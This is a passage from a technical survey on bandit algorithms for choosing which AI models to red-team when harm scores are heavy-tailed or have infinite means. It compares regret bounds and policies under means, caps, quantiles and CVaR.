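With finite variance, this becomes $c + 2d \ge 2$. Robust UCB, which is given $u$, has $c = 0$ and $d = 1/2$. Without $u$, a policy with $c = 0$ must have $d = 1$, so on the hardest problems it does barely better than a team that learns nothing. A policy with a low $c$ runs few tests on arms that look weak, so it can miss a rare, enormous reward in one of them.

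The balanced choice is $c = d = 2/3$. Genalti and Metelli achieve it, up to logarithmic factors, with a policy that explores the arms on a fixed schedule, compares them by median of means and then commits to one. At $T = 10{,}000$, $T^{2/3}$ is 464 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 100. If the team doesn't know $\varepsilon$ either, the same policy still has sublinear regret for each fixed $\varepsilon$, but no policy can guarantee this uniformly as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0. Heavy tails matter in the worst case, since *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* gives a policy with regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ when scores are bounded but their range is unknown.

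### Harm has a floor but no ceiling

Harm is never negative, so harms the team hasn't seen yet can only raise a model's mean harm. Data alone can therefore bound the mean from below but not from above. To get a lower bound, the team caps every harm at some level, which makes the scores bounded, and applies Hoeffding's inequality. The bound also holds for the true mean, which is at least as high as the capped mean. For example, if a model does harm of 10 or more in 100 of 1,000 tests, its mean harm is at least 0.61 with 95% confidence, however heavy its tail is.

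To find the most harmful model, the team rules out others by showing that their mean harm is low. This requires an upper bound on each mean, which the data can't provide. Lower bounds are enough to find the safest model, because the team rules out a model by showing that its mean harm is high. A UCB rule for this search tests the model with the lowest plausible mean harm, so it never needs an upper bound.

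We can treat minus harm as a reward with a known ceiling of zero. Honda and Takemura (2012), in *Finite-time Regret Bound of a Bandit Algorithm for the Semi-bounded Support Model*, study rewards that have a known ceiling and no floor. If $m > 0$ is the mean harm of the safest model and $X$ is the harm from arm $a$, their formula becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\inf} = \max_{0\le\lambda\le 1/m}\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\big(1+\lambda(X-m)\big)\big].$$

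At $\lambda = 0$ the expectation is 0, and its slope there is $\mu_a - m$. The slope is positive for every model more harmful than the safest, so $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ is positive too.

A short argument shows that this doesn't depend on a moment bound. Let $\nu'$ be any harm distribution with a mean below $m$, and let $h(X) = 1+\lambda(X-m)$, which is never negative for the allowed $\lambda$. The average of $h$ under $\nu'$ is at most 1. By Jensen's inequality,

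$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu_a}[\ln h(X)] - \mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu') \le \ln\mathbb{E}_{\nu'}[h(X)] \le 0,$$

so the divergence to every such $\nu'$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_{\nu_a}[\ln h(X)]$.

With Models B and C as before, C is now the weak arm. The formula gives 0.0039, the same as if the team knew that no harm could exceed 1, so the Lai–Robbins bound is about 2,350 tests of C at $T = 10{,}000$. Honda and Takemura prove in general that $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ doesn't change when the class allows unlimited losses. For C to be the safer model, its harm distribution would need a lower mean, and adding enormous harms can't lower the mean.

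Their policy, DMED, keeps testing an arm until the number of tests times the estimated $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ exceeds about $\ln t$. They prove that it can get arbitrarily close to the Lai–Robbins constant. But the proof assumes that the moment-generating function is finite near zero, and heavy-tailed harm violates this. Do and Nguyen point out that a 2015 theorem by Honda and Takemura needs the assumption only for an optimal arm. That version would cover a case where the safest model has bounded harm, like C, and the others have heavy tails with finite means.

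### Finding the safest model without a moment bound

The safest model may have a heavy tail as well. Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023), in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, handle this case under a condition called *truncated non-positivity*. It requires that the reward $Y$ of the best arm satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\,\mathbf{1}\{|Y|>M\}\big] \le 0 \quad\text{for every } M\ge 0,$$

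where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{|Y|>M\}$ is 1 for rewards larger than $M$ in absolute value and 0 otherwise. Minus harm is never positive, so it always meets the condition. Every arm must still have a finite moment of some order $1+\varepsilon$, but their policy, AdaR-UCB, needs neither $\varepsilon$ nor its bound $u$. They prove that

$$R_T \le \sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\left[\left(120\left(\frac{u}{\Delta_a}\right)^{1/\varepsilon} + \frac{24\,\Delta_a}{P(X_a\neq 0)}\right)\ln\frac{T}{2} + 20\,\Delta_a\right].$$

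Apart from constants and the term with $P(X_a \neq 0)$, this matches what robust UCB achieves with known parameters.

AdaR-UCB divides the harms from each model into two halves. It uses one half to choose a truncation threshold, and the other to compute a truncated mean and a margin based on the observed variance. Truncation makes a model look safer than it is, by an amount the policy doesn't know. This error could make a policy searching for the most harmful model drop that model. It does no lasting damage when the policy is searching for the safest model, because a model that looks too safe gets more tests.

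Genalti and colleagues also prove that, without an extra condition, a policy that isn't given $u$ can't match the worst-case guarantee of one that is. With finite variance, if $u$ could be 10,000 times larger on one problem than on another, a policy without $u$ exceeds that guarantee by a factor of at least order 10 on one of them. For a policy already given the moments, the condition doesn't change the order of the worst-case regret. The search for the safest model therefore avoids the extra regret from not knowing the tail, but not the regret caused by heavy tails themselves.

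Symmetry is another condition that makes the moment parameters unnecessary. In *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji (2024) assume that every arm's rewards are symmetric about their mean. This assumption is clearly false for harm that is usually 0 and occasionally huge.

When harm is rare, AdaR-UCB can need more tests than the budget allows. With $T = 10{,}000$, it needs about 100 harmful episodes in one half of a model's data to choose a threshold for that model, and until then it gives the model an infinite index. A model that does harm in 1% of episodes would need about 20,400 tests, and one with Model C's rate of 2% about 10,200. The indices of Models A, B and C would therefore all stay infinite for the whole budget, and a policy that broke ties evenly would split the tests equally. This requirement also adds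 a term to the regret, and Genalti and colleagues say they don't know whether that term is avoidable.

### How much of the mean can stay hidden

A team looking for the most harmful model has no such automatic condition, but it may be willing to assume something weaker than a known moment bound. In November 2026, Do and Nguyen worked out the assumption it needs, which they call *visibility*. The best arm's large harms may not have appeared yet, so the condition limits how much of that arm's mean can stay hidden.

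Let $X$ be the harm from the best arm and $\mu^*$ its mean. Leave out any set of outcomes with total probability $p \le q$, and let $E$ be the outcomes that remain. The arm is visible with constants $a$ and $q$ if, for every such set,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu^*)\,\mathbf{1}\{X\notin E\}\big] \le a\sqrt{p\,v_E}, \qquad v_E = (1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(X\mid X\in E).$$

After about $1/p$ tests, the omitted outcomes have typically not occurred, and the average of the observed harms has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p\,v_E}$. Visibility means that the missing part of the mean is at most $a$ times this standard error, so a margin based on the observed spread can cover it.

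Their policy, VT-UCB, takes $a$, $q$ and $T$ as inputs. It discards about $24\ln T$ of the most extreme harms from each arm, averages the rest and adds a margin proportional to $1+a$. If the best arm is visible and every arm has a finite mean, the policy has logarithmic regret, even if no arm has a finite higher moment. This result is compatible with the theorem of Ashutosh and colleagues because the constants $a$ and $q$ rule out best arms whose mean comes too much from rare, extreme harms.

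Do and Nguyen also prove a converse. It covers strategies that, against a best arm with constant reward, test a competitor with standard deviation $\sigma$ and gap $\Delta$ at most

$$\ln T\left[C_0 + \left(\frac{C_1\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\right]$$

times for fixed $C_0$ and $C_1$. Take any distribution that isn't visible with $a = 4C_1$ and $q$ equal to the smaller of $1/2$ and $1/(8C_0)$. Some constant competitor then makes the strategy's regret grow like a power of $T$. For strategies of this kind, visibility is both sufficient and necessary, up to the constants.

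The team still has to supply the constants $a$ and $q$, and it can't check them against data because they describe harms that haven't happened. Do and Nguyen show that a policy that doesn't know these constants can't have logarithmic regret on every problem with a visible best arm. Letting the inputs grow over time multiplies regret by a factor that increases without limit, though as slowly as the team likes. Ashutosh and colleagues' remedy has the same kind of drawback.

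For rare harms, $q$ has to be very small. If the most harmful model does harm in only 1% of episodes, excluding those episodes leaves zero variance, so the condition can hold only if $q$ is below 1%. VT-UCB would then begin by testing each model more than 44,000 times at $T = 10{,}000$.

The policy learns slowly even on easy problems. In Do and Nguyen's simulation of 20,000 episodes with two normal arms whose means differed by 0.3, its regret was 2,866, compared with 3,000 for an equal split and 53 for a UCB rule that knew the variance. The policy is far too cautious for a red team's budget, so their result is best read as an account of what a team must assume.

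When the goal is to find the safest model, a version of VT-UCB that measures spread from zero works with $a = q = 1/2$ for any tail, because the negative of harm always satisfies the corresponding condition.

Logarithmic regret can still be useless in this setting because the constant multiplying $\ln T$ can be too large. Do and Nguyen's example amounts to a choice between two models. One always does a harm of about 0.53. The other is harmless in 90% of episodes, but its harm exceeds $y$ with probability $0.27/(y(\ln y)^2)$ for $y \ge e$, so its mean is about 0.54 and all its higher moments are infinite. $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ is positive, but with a gap of 0.01 between the means it is so small that a consistent policy needs about $5\times10^{15}\ln T$ tests of the more harmful model.

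### The safest model may still be dangerous

Finding the safest model doesn't establish how safe it is. The search policies rely on lower bounds on harm, but a developer about to release the chosen model needs an upper bound. Bahadur and Savage's result shows that such a bound can't be obtained without further assumptions.

Suppose the preferred model has shown no harm in 9,000 tests. If it causes harm of one billion once in 100,000 episodes, its mean harm is 10,000 per episode, and the tests had a 91% chance of missing it. A consistent policy would eventually find the harm, because it keeps testing the model it prefers, but the model might be in use long before then.

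Assuming a moment bound gives an upper limit on the mean, but that limit depends heavily on the bound assumed. If the team assumes that the second moment of harm is at most 25, then 9,000 harmless tests put the mean below 0.091 with 95% confidence. If it allows a second moment of $10^{13}$, as the rare billion-sized harm would require, the same tests only put the mean below about 58,000.

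## When the mean harm is infinite

All the guarantees so far assume that every model's mean harm is finite. The severities of Models A and B have tail indices of 0.7 and 0.9, so both means are infinite and we have to recheck the theory, starting with the definition of regret.

### Gaps between infinite means

Even theories built for Pareto distributions don't cover this case. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling with Noninformative Priors for Pareto Bandits* (2023) derives the exact constant in the lower bound on regret when every arm is Pareto, but it allows only tail indices above 1, because the gap between two arms is otherwise undefined. Do and Nguyen's guarantee also requires finite means.

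If A were the only model with an infinite mean, it would be the most harmful one, and a single test of any other model would add infinite regret. But B's mean is also infinite, so the gap between them is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The team could instead subtract the total harm each model produced in a given run. That difference is always finite, but it has no expected value, so there is still no expected regret for a policy to minimise.

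Chen and Wang propose a way to rank two such losses. Instead of subtracting the means, they subtract the quantiles and then add up the differences. Let $Q(p)$ be the harm level that an episode stays below with probability $p$. Model A is worse than Model B if

$$\int_0^1 \big(Q_A(p) - Q_B(p)\big)\,dp > 0.$$

They call this an "overtaking criterion", after a similar device in economics. Here the integral is plus infinity, so A is the more harmful model. The team now has a best arm but no finite gap, so testing B still incurs infinite regret. The ranking also comes entirely from harms above 100,000, which the team will almost certainly not see in 10,000 episodes.

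### Averages that keep growing

A policy can still compute averages, since every observed harm is finite. But as Chen and Wang recall, the average of independent draws with an infinite mean tends to infinity with probability 1.

The rate follows from the largest harms. If a model does harm in a share $q$ of episodes, then in $n$ tests it exceeds the level $(qn)^{1/\alpha}$ once on average. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the few largest harms make up much of the total, so the total is of the same order as that level. Dividing by $n$ gives

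$$\text{typical average} \approx \text{constant}\times q^{1/\alpha}\, n^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

The exponent $1/\alpha-1$ is 0.43 for A and 0.11 for B, so in the long run, running ten times as many tests multiplies the typical average by about 2.7 for A and 1.3 for B. At $\alpha = 1$, the average grows like $\ln n$.

The table shows the median of each model's average harm, calculated by approximating total harm with a stable distribution, which replaces the normal distribution as the limit for sums of such heavy-tailed harms.

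| Tests of each model | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

A's average harm typically makes it look like the safest of the three models after 10,000 tests, puts it between C and B after a million, and makes it look like the worst after 100 million. Each average depends on how many tests the team has run, so none of them estimates a property of A alone.

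More tests don't make the averages more reliable either. When the variance is finite, the spread of an average shrinks relative to the mean as data accumulate. For A, the spread stays in proportion to the average's typical value. However long the team tests, there is about a 10% chance that A's average is more than seven times the median of that average. In a long run of tests, A's total harm is on average only 3.3 times the largest harm from a single test.

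A rule based on average harm therefore depends heavily on the largest harm seen so far. Suppose A's 1,000th test returns a harm of 500. A's average rises by 0.5, and even if A never does harm again, the average stays above 0.02 until the 25,000th test. In a search for the most harmful model, the rule would prefer A to C for the rest of the budget. In a search for the safest model, it would drop A, which was probably its first choice one test earlier. Dropping A is correct, but the rule does so because of a harm that doesn't occur in most runs of this length.

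Unequal numbers of tests add a further distortion, because a model that has had more tests tends to look more harmful for that reason alone. An average of several Pareto draws with $\alpha \le 1$ is more likely than a single draw to be high, and a theorem by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, implies that each extra draw raises the chance further. They extend the result to Pareto variables that arise only when a triggering event, usually a rare one, occurs, which is how A and B produce harm. In the search for the most harmful model, the policy gives more tests to whichever model looks worst, and those extra tests tend to make it look worse still.

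### Ruling out a model with infinite mean harm

The search for the safest model is less affected, as long as that model has a finite mean. C is then the best arm, and the team can count how many tests it spends on A and B, even though each of those tests has infinite regret. "Consistent" needs a new definition, because any policy that tests A or B has infinite regret. It can mean that the number of tests of every losing arm grows more slowly than any power of $T$. The proof of the Lai–Robbins bound compares numbers of tests before it uses the gaps between means, so that part still holds without changes.

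The required number of tests still depends on $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$. Honda and Takemura's formula gives it as the largest average of $\ln(1+\lambda(X-m))$ over the allowed $\lambda$, where $m = 0.02$ is the mean harm of C. The logarithm of a Pareto variable has a finite mean ($1/\alpha$ at scale 1) even when the variable itself does not, so the formula gives a finite value for A and B. Honda and Takemura's proof assumes at one step that the losing arm has a finite mean, but the formula can be checked here without that assumption. The argument from Jensen's inequality shows that no distribution with mean at most $m$ has a divergence below the formula's value. Dividing the probability of each harm $x$ by $1+\lambda(x-m)$, at the best $\lambda$, gives a distribution with mean exactly $m$ whose divergence equals that value.

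The following figures come from evaluating the formula numerically for the two models in this example. They don't appear in Honda and Takemura's papers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ to a mean below 0.02 | 0.0000086 | 0.00205 |
| $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ at $T = 10{,}000$ | about 1.08 million tests | about 4,500 tests |

The budget is 10,000 tests, so B is within reach and A is not.

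The difference comes from how large a harm must be to count as evidence that A or B is more harmful than C. If every harm above 2.6 counted as 2.6, B's mean would equal C's. B exceeds that level about 42 times in 10,000 episodes. For A the corresponding level is about 570, which A exceeds once in 85,000 episodes. The safe distribution hardest to tell from A leaves small harms almost unchanged, halves the frequency of harms of about 1,100, and reduces the frequency of larger ones even more. A team that has never seen a harm of that size has little evidence against that distribution.

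A known policy has a guarantee that covers this case. Honda and Takemura (2015), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of a New Bandit Algorithm for Semi-Bounded Rewards*, turn their earlier policy DMED into an index rule called IMED. In the search for the safest model, it tests the arm with the lowest value of

$$N_a\,\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}(\hat\nu_a,\hat m) + \ln N_a,$$

where $\hat\nu_a$ is the observed distribution of arm $a$'s harms and $\hat m$ is the lowest average so far. For the model that currently looks safest the first term is zero. Another model gets a test only when the evidence against it is small compared with the logarithm of the leader's number of tests.

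They prove that the expected number of tests of a losing arm is at most $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ to leading order. The theorem requires light tails only for an optimal arm, and C meets this condition because its harm is bounded. The steps that deal with the losing arm use averages of a logarithm and never the arm's mean, so they seem to hold for A and B. A sharper version of the theorem, in which the remaining terms stay bounded, assumes light tails for every arm.

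None of this helps much at $T = 10{,}000$. The figure of a million tests for A can't describe how a policy would divide 10,000, and the formula allocates A less than the whole budget only when $T$ exceeds about 1.7 million. At $T = 10{,}000$, A will usually be the leader. Even if A received all 10,000 tests, there would be about a 71% chance that its average was still below 0.02. The median of A's average doesn't pass C's mean until A has received about 45,000 tests. A team using IMED would probably run most of its tests on A and then name it the safest model.

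If C drops out and the team has to choose between A and B, the method fails. By the same formula, showing that A's mean harm is above 1, rather than above 0.02, would take about 7.7 billion tests. The number of tests grows without limit as the level rises, so no amount of testing can show that a mean is infinite. Testing alone also can't show that a mean is finite, because it can't put an upper bound on the mean.

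### A cap decides the ranking

The usual remedy is to cap harm at some level $M$, which makes every mean finite. For a Pareto severity with scale 1 and $\alpha < 1$, the capped mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(X,M)] = q\left(1+\frac{M^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

| Cap $M$ | Model A | Model B | Model C | Most harmful | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | C | A |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.02 | B | A |
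| 1 million | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.02 | B | C |
| 1 billion | 1.67 | 0.70 | 0.02 | A | C |

C is the most harmful model for caps up to about 2.6, B for caps from there to about 9.2 million, and A for larger caps. The capped mean grows like $M^{0.3}$ for A and $M^{0.1}$ for B, so A eventually overtakes B, no matter how rare A's harms are.

The choice of cap matters less for identifying the safest model than for identifying the most harmful one. C is the safest under any cap above about 570, so a team that worries about harms in the millions can identify it without deciding between a cap of one million and one of one billion. To identify the most harmful model, the team does have to decide, and the test data don't help. Choosing a cap means judging how bad the worst outcomes could be, even when the team picks a round number for convenience.

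A high cap also makes some policies perform worse in the search for the safest model, where the ranking is stable. Honda and Takemura describe a network that can fetch the same data from several sources, where the goal is to get the shortest delays. A time limit would bound the delays, but an engineer would normally set it far above ordinary delays, and policies that use only averages then tend to do poorly.

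The same happens to KL-UCB here. With harms divided by one million, its guarantee for ruling out B rises to about 17 million tests. The bound based on the whole distribution stays at about 4,500, because the cap changes only harms that hardly affect the average logarithm. A team that must cap harm in this search should choose a rule based on the whole distribution, such as IMED.

### A remote cap doesn't save the budget

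In the search for the most harmful model, a cap makes $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ positive again, because an unseen harm can't be larger than $M$. For a losing arm with capped mean $\mu_a$ and gap $\Delta$, a hidden harm of size $M$ makes the arm the best one if its probability is just above $\Delta/(M-\mu_a)$, and the divergence is then at most about that probability. When $M$ is much larger than the means, a consistent policy therefore needs at least about

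$$\frac{M}{\Delta}\,\ln T$$

tests of every losing arm.

With a cap of one million, B is the most harmful model and the gap to A is 0.10. The formula then gives 92 million tests of A, which is a lower limit because the formula considers only one kind of alternative. Computing $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ over all distributions between 0 and one million gives about 280 million tests. With a cap of one billion, A is the most harmful model, and the team would need at least 9.6 billion tests of B.

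Multiplying by the gap gives a regret of at least about $M\ln T$ for each losing arm, whatever the size of its gap. With a cap of one million and 10,000 episodes, this is about 9.2 million, but a team that ran every episode on A would have a regret of only 1,000. The theorem is correct, but it applies only at horizons longer than any red team will reach.

At realistic horizons, UCB1 with a very high cap hardly reacts to the data. After 3,333 tests of each model, the margin it adds to each average is about 74,000 on the original scale of harm, while the averages will usually be below 1. It would therefore split the episodes almost equally. Even a harm of one million would raise a model's average by only 300 and lead to fewer than 30 extra tests of that model by the end.

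Simulations in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* show the same behaviour with much milder scores. The simulations ran UCB on ten arms for 100,000 rounds with different guesses of the scale. When the guess was too large, UCB played essentially at random. When the scores varied a lot, guesses 10 or 100 times too small made regret grow linearly. When the scores varied less, a guess 10 times too small helped, but one 100 times too small still failed.

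The paper also tests a rule that replaces the guess with the range of scores seen so far. This rule had no matching guarantee and didn't perform particularly well. It would have another weakness here, because one record harm from Model A or B would widen the margins of all three models at once. Even before such a record, the largest harm in 10,000 episodes would typically be in the hundreds or just below, making the margins far wider than the differences between the averages.

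A low enough cap brings the number of tests within the budget. At $M = 10$, B has the highest capped mean, 0.036, and the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 3,700 tests of A and 6,200 of C, just under 10,000 in total. At $M = 100$, C alone would need at least 19,000. So the team can search by capped mean within its budget only if it treats a harm of 10 and a harm of one billion as equally bad.

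## Scoring models by a quantile, CVaR or another risk measure

A quantile, like a low cap, doesn't depend on how severe the worst harms are. With a quantile, however, the team chooses a probability instead of a harm level, and it can compare that probability with the number of tests it can run. CVaR counts the extreme harms in full, so it has most of the same problems as the mean.

### The lower bound for any score

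The proof of the Lai–Robbins bound uses the mean in only two places. It invents a second world in which the losing arm has the highest mean, and it multiplies numbers of tests by gaps to get regret. Any other risk functional $\rho$ can replace the mean in both. If $\rho^*$ is the highest score among the arms, the divergence becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}^{\rho}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\rho^*) = \inf\{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu') : \nu'\in\mathcal{D},\ \rho(\nu') > \rho^*\},$$

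and the bound keeps its form:

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}^{\rho}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\rho^*)}.$$

Saux (2024), in *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making*, proves this for nearly any risk measure. Every arm's score must be finite, the arms must be free to vary separately, and the policy must be consistent when arms are ranked by $\rho$. For any losing arm, the class must also contain a distribution that would make that arm the best, a property Saux calls *confusable*. The theorem doesn't require $\rho$ to be continuous or convex.

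The confusable condition can fail in the search for the safest model. Model A does harm in only 0.1% of episodes, so its 99.5% quantile is 0. Harm is never negative, so no model can have a lower quantile. The bound then sets no minimum amount of testing for B or C.

Regret also changes meaning, because it now adds up differences in score. A quantile describes a whole distribution and does not accumulate from one episode to the next. The argument that each find has value as it comes in therefore supports regret based on mean harm better than regret based on a quantile. The number of tests used on losing arms still matters under any score.

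### Quantiles need no assumption about the tail

Let $\tau$ be the stated small probability, so the quantile is the smallest level that an episode's harm exceeds with probability at most $\tau$. Let $x^*$ be the highest quantile among the arms and $p_a$ the probability that harm from arm $a$ exceeds $x^*$. An alternative distribution $\nu'$ has a quantile above $x^*$ exactly when harm drawn from it exceeds $x^*$ with probability $p' > \tau$.

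Suppose the team records only whether each harm exceeds $x^*$. By the data-processing inequality, this can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu') \ge \mathrm{kl}(p_a,p') \ge \mathrm{kl}(p_a,\tau).$$

The second inequality holds because $p_a \le \tau < p'$. An alternative can come as close to this limit as we like. It multiplies the probability of every harm above $x^*$ by one factor and the probability of everything else by another, so that the chance of exceeding $x^*$ ends up just above $\tau$. If arm $a$ never exceeds $x^*$, the alternative puts the new probability on any larger harm. Therefore

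$$\mathrm{KL}^{\rho}_{\inf}(\nu_a,x^*) = \mathrm{kl}(p_a,\tau).$$

This is the divergence between two harm rates, as when every harm counts as 1, except that only harms above $x^*$ count. It holds over the class of all harm distributions, including those with infinite mean. An unseen harm can raise the mean even if it is very rare, provided it is large enough. Only frequent harms can raise the quantile, and the team can rule those out by testing.

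At the 99.5% quantile, $\tau = 0.005$. Model B exceeds a level $x \geq 1$ with probability $0.01\,x^{-0.9}$, which equals 0.005 at $x = 2^{1/0.9} \approx 2.16$, so its quantile is 2.16. Model C's quantile is 1 and Model A's is 0, so B is the most harmful by this measure. C never exceeds 2.16, so its divergence is $\mathrm{kl}(0, 0.005) = 0.00501$. A exceeds 2.16 with probability 0.00058, so its divergence is 0.00317. At $T = 10{,}000$ the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 1,840 tests of C and 2,900 of A, which leaves 5,260 for B.

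The same calculation at other levels gives the following.

| Level exceeded in | Model A | Model B | Model C | Most harmful | Tests of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of episodes | 0 | 0 | 1 | C | A 810, B 9,600 |
| 0.5% of episodes | 0 | 2.16 | 1 | B | A 2,900, C 1,840 |
| 0.1% of episodes | 0 | 12.9 | 1 | B | A 17,200, C 9,200 |
| 1 episode in 10 million | 518,000 | 359,000 | 1 | A | B 2.1 billion, C 92 million |

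Only the second row fits the budget. Since $p_a$ can't be below 0, every losing arm needs at least $\ln T/(-\ln(1-\tau))$ tests, or roughly $\ln T/\tau$. With two losing arms and 10,000 episodes, $\tau$ must be at least about 0.0018. A team with this budget can therefore rank three models by a 99.5% quantile but not by a 99.9% one.

### When the quantile jumps

The table leaves out the 99% quantile because the logarithmic bound fails there. Model B does harm in exactly 1% of episodes, so its 99% quantile is 0, and C is the most harmful model with a quantile of 1. If B's harm rate were even slightly higher, its quantile would be above 1 and B would be the most harmful. For B, $p_a = \tau$, so the divergence is 0 and no multiple of $\ln T$ tests is enough.

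Nearby levels are expensive too. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the inequality

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,\tau) \le \frac{(p-\tau)^2}{\tau(1-\tau)},$$

so the required number of tests grows at least as fast as $1/(p_a-\tau)^2$ when $p_a$ approaches $\tau$. At the 98.9% quantile, the formula gives about 194,000 tests of B.

An optimistic rule does badly at such a jump. B's observed share of harms above 1 stays close to 1%, so a slightly higher share always remains plausible, and the rule keeps testing B. Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee (2014), in *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, give an example of the same failure for scores that depend on the mean and variance, where the score is bad at one exact point and good all around it. An arm at that point always looks promising, because its estimates almost never land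 exactly there. They show that learning is possible if no arm sits at a discontinuity.

This is also why some general results exclude quantiles. Chang and Tan (2021), in *A Unifying Theory of Thompson Sampling for Continuous Risk-Averse Bandits*, prove that one sampling rule attains the lower bound for many continuous risk functionals when scores take finitely many values. The quantile isn't continuous, so their theorem doesn't cover it. A harm rate will rarely equal $\tau$ exactly, but a team can't check this beforehand, and even a rate close to $\tau$ can require many attempts. It would be sensible to check two or three neighbouring quantile levels before relying on one.

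### An index from ordered harms

A matching index needs an upper confidence bound on a quantile. Torossian, Garivier and Picheny (2019), in *X-Armed Bandits*, build one from the sorted observations. Let $\hat p_a(x)$ be the share of arm $a$'s tests with harm above $x$. With KL-UCB's threshold $\ln t$ in place of their fixed confidence level, the index is

$$U_a(t) = \min\{x : \hat p_a(x)\le\tau,\ N_a\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p_a(x),\tau)\ge\ln t\},$$

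or infinity if $N_a$ is too small for any $x$ to qualify. In other words, it is the lowest level that the data show to be exceeded less often than $\tau$.

At $t = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.005$, the index of a model with 2,000 tests is its largest observed harm. With 5,000 tests, the index is the seventh-largest harm. The six larger harms could each be a billion without changing the index, whereas an average would depend almost entirely on them.

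The index is infinite until a model has had about $\ln t/0.00501$ tests. If ties are split evenly, roughly the first 5,100 episodes are divided equally among the three models, about 1,700 each. These episodes are a large part of the budget, but Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound, would give a finite index only after $\ln t/(2\tau^2)$ tests, or about 184,000 per model.

Torossian and colleagues tested both kinds of bound on choosing the best value of a continuous input, where only the final choice counts. For a 90% quantile, the version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 15,000 samples to match the accuracy the KL version reached with 5,000. They also ran the quantile method with noise from a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean, and the error still fell as the budget grew. They could not run their CVaR method on that problem.

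They leave cumulative regret to future work, so they don't prove that the index attains the lower bound. The index probably attains it when no arm has $p_a = \tau$. A losing arm's index stays above $x^*$ only while $N_a\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p_a(x^*),\tau)$ is below $\ln t$. Here $\hat p_a(x^*)$ is an ordinary harm rate, the kind of quantity that Garivier and Cappé analyse for KL-UCB. By the same reasoning, a losing arm gets $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(p_a,\tau)$ tests to leading order.

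### CVaR brings back the tail

CVaR at level $\tau$ is infinite for A and B because their means are infinite. Even when CVaR is finite, a harm the team has not yet seen can raise it without limit, just as it can raise the mean. In the search for the most harmful model, $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ is therefore 0 unless the team knows a bound on harm or on one of its moments.

The ranking again depends on the cap on harm. With a cap of one million, the average over the worst 0.5% of episodes is about 60 for B and 42 for A. With a cap of one billion, it is 139 for B and 334 for A. Even with the lower cap, confirming the ranking takes far more tests than the budget allows. A would overtake B if it had a hidden harm of one million with a probability of only about 1 in 11 million, and ruling that out takes at least 99 million tests of A.

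The search for the safest model is easier, as it was with the mean. CVaR can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \min_z\left\{z + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-z)^+\big]\right\},$$

where $(X-z)^+$ is the amount by which harm exceeds $z$, or 0 if it doesn't. A model's CVaR is therefore below $c$ exactly when, for some $z$ between 0 and $c$, the mean of $(X-z)^+$ is below $\tau(c-z)$. This is a condition on the mean of a quantity with a floor at 0, so Honda and Takemura's formula applies for each $z$, and the smallest result is $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$. It is positive without any assumption about the tail.

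For $\tau = 0.005$, Model C has a CVaR of 1 and is the safest. Evaluating the formula numerically at $T = 10{,}000$ gives about 890 tests of B and 80,000 of A. Scoring by the mean required far more, 4,500 and 1.08 million, because the tests had to show that A's mean harm was above 0.02 instead of 0.005. The 80,000 tests of A are still eight times the total budget.

Several policies have guarantees under stronger assumptions. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) states the lower bound for CVaR and gives two versions of Thompson sampling that attain it. One requires a known, finite set of possible scores, which suits judges' ratings. The other is for continuous scores with a known upper limit. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) gives a version for normally distributed scores that attains the corresponding bound under conditions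 on the standard deviations and the tail fraction.

*A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria* (Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi, 2018) gives a UCB rule for many risk measures. For CVaR, the rule's margin is proportional to the larger of $c$ and $c^2$, where $c$ is the usual $\sqrt{\ln t/N_a}$. The squared term is larger when an arm has had few tests, so the rule explores more at the start. The guarantee requires sub-Gaussian scores, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. None of these three guarantees covers a Pareto severity without a cap.

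### The price of a smaller tail fraction

Making the tail fraction smaller raises the cost even when scores lie between 0 and 1. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, study policies that maximise the average of the worst $\tau$ share of rewards. With reward equal to 1 minus harm, this is the search for the safest model. They prove that for every policy there is some problem, which may differ from policy to policy, on which its expected regret is at least

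$$\frac{1}{24e}\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)\,T}{\tau}}.$$

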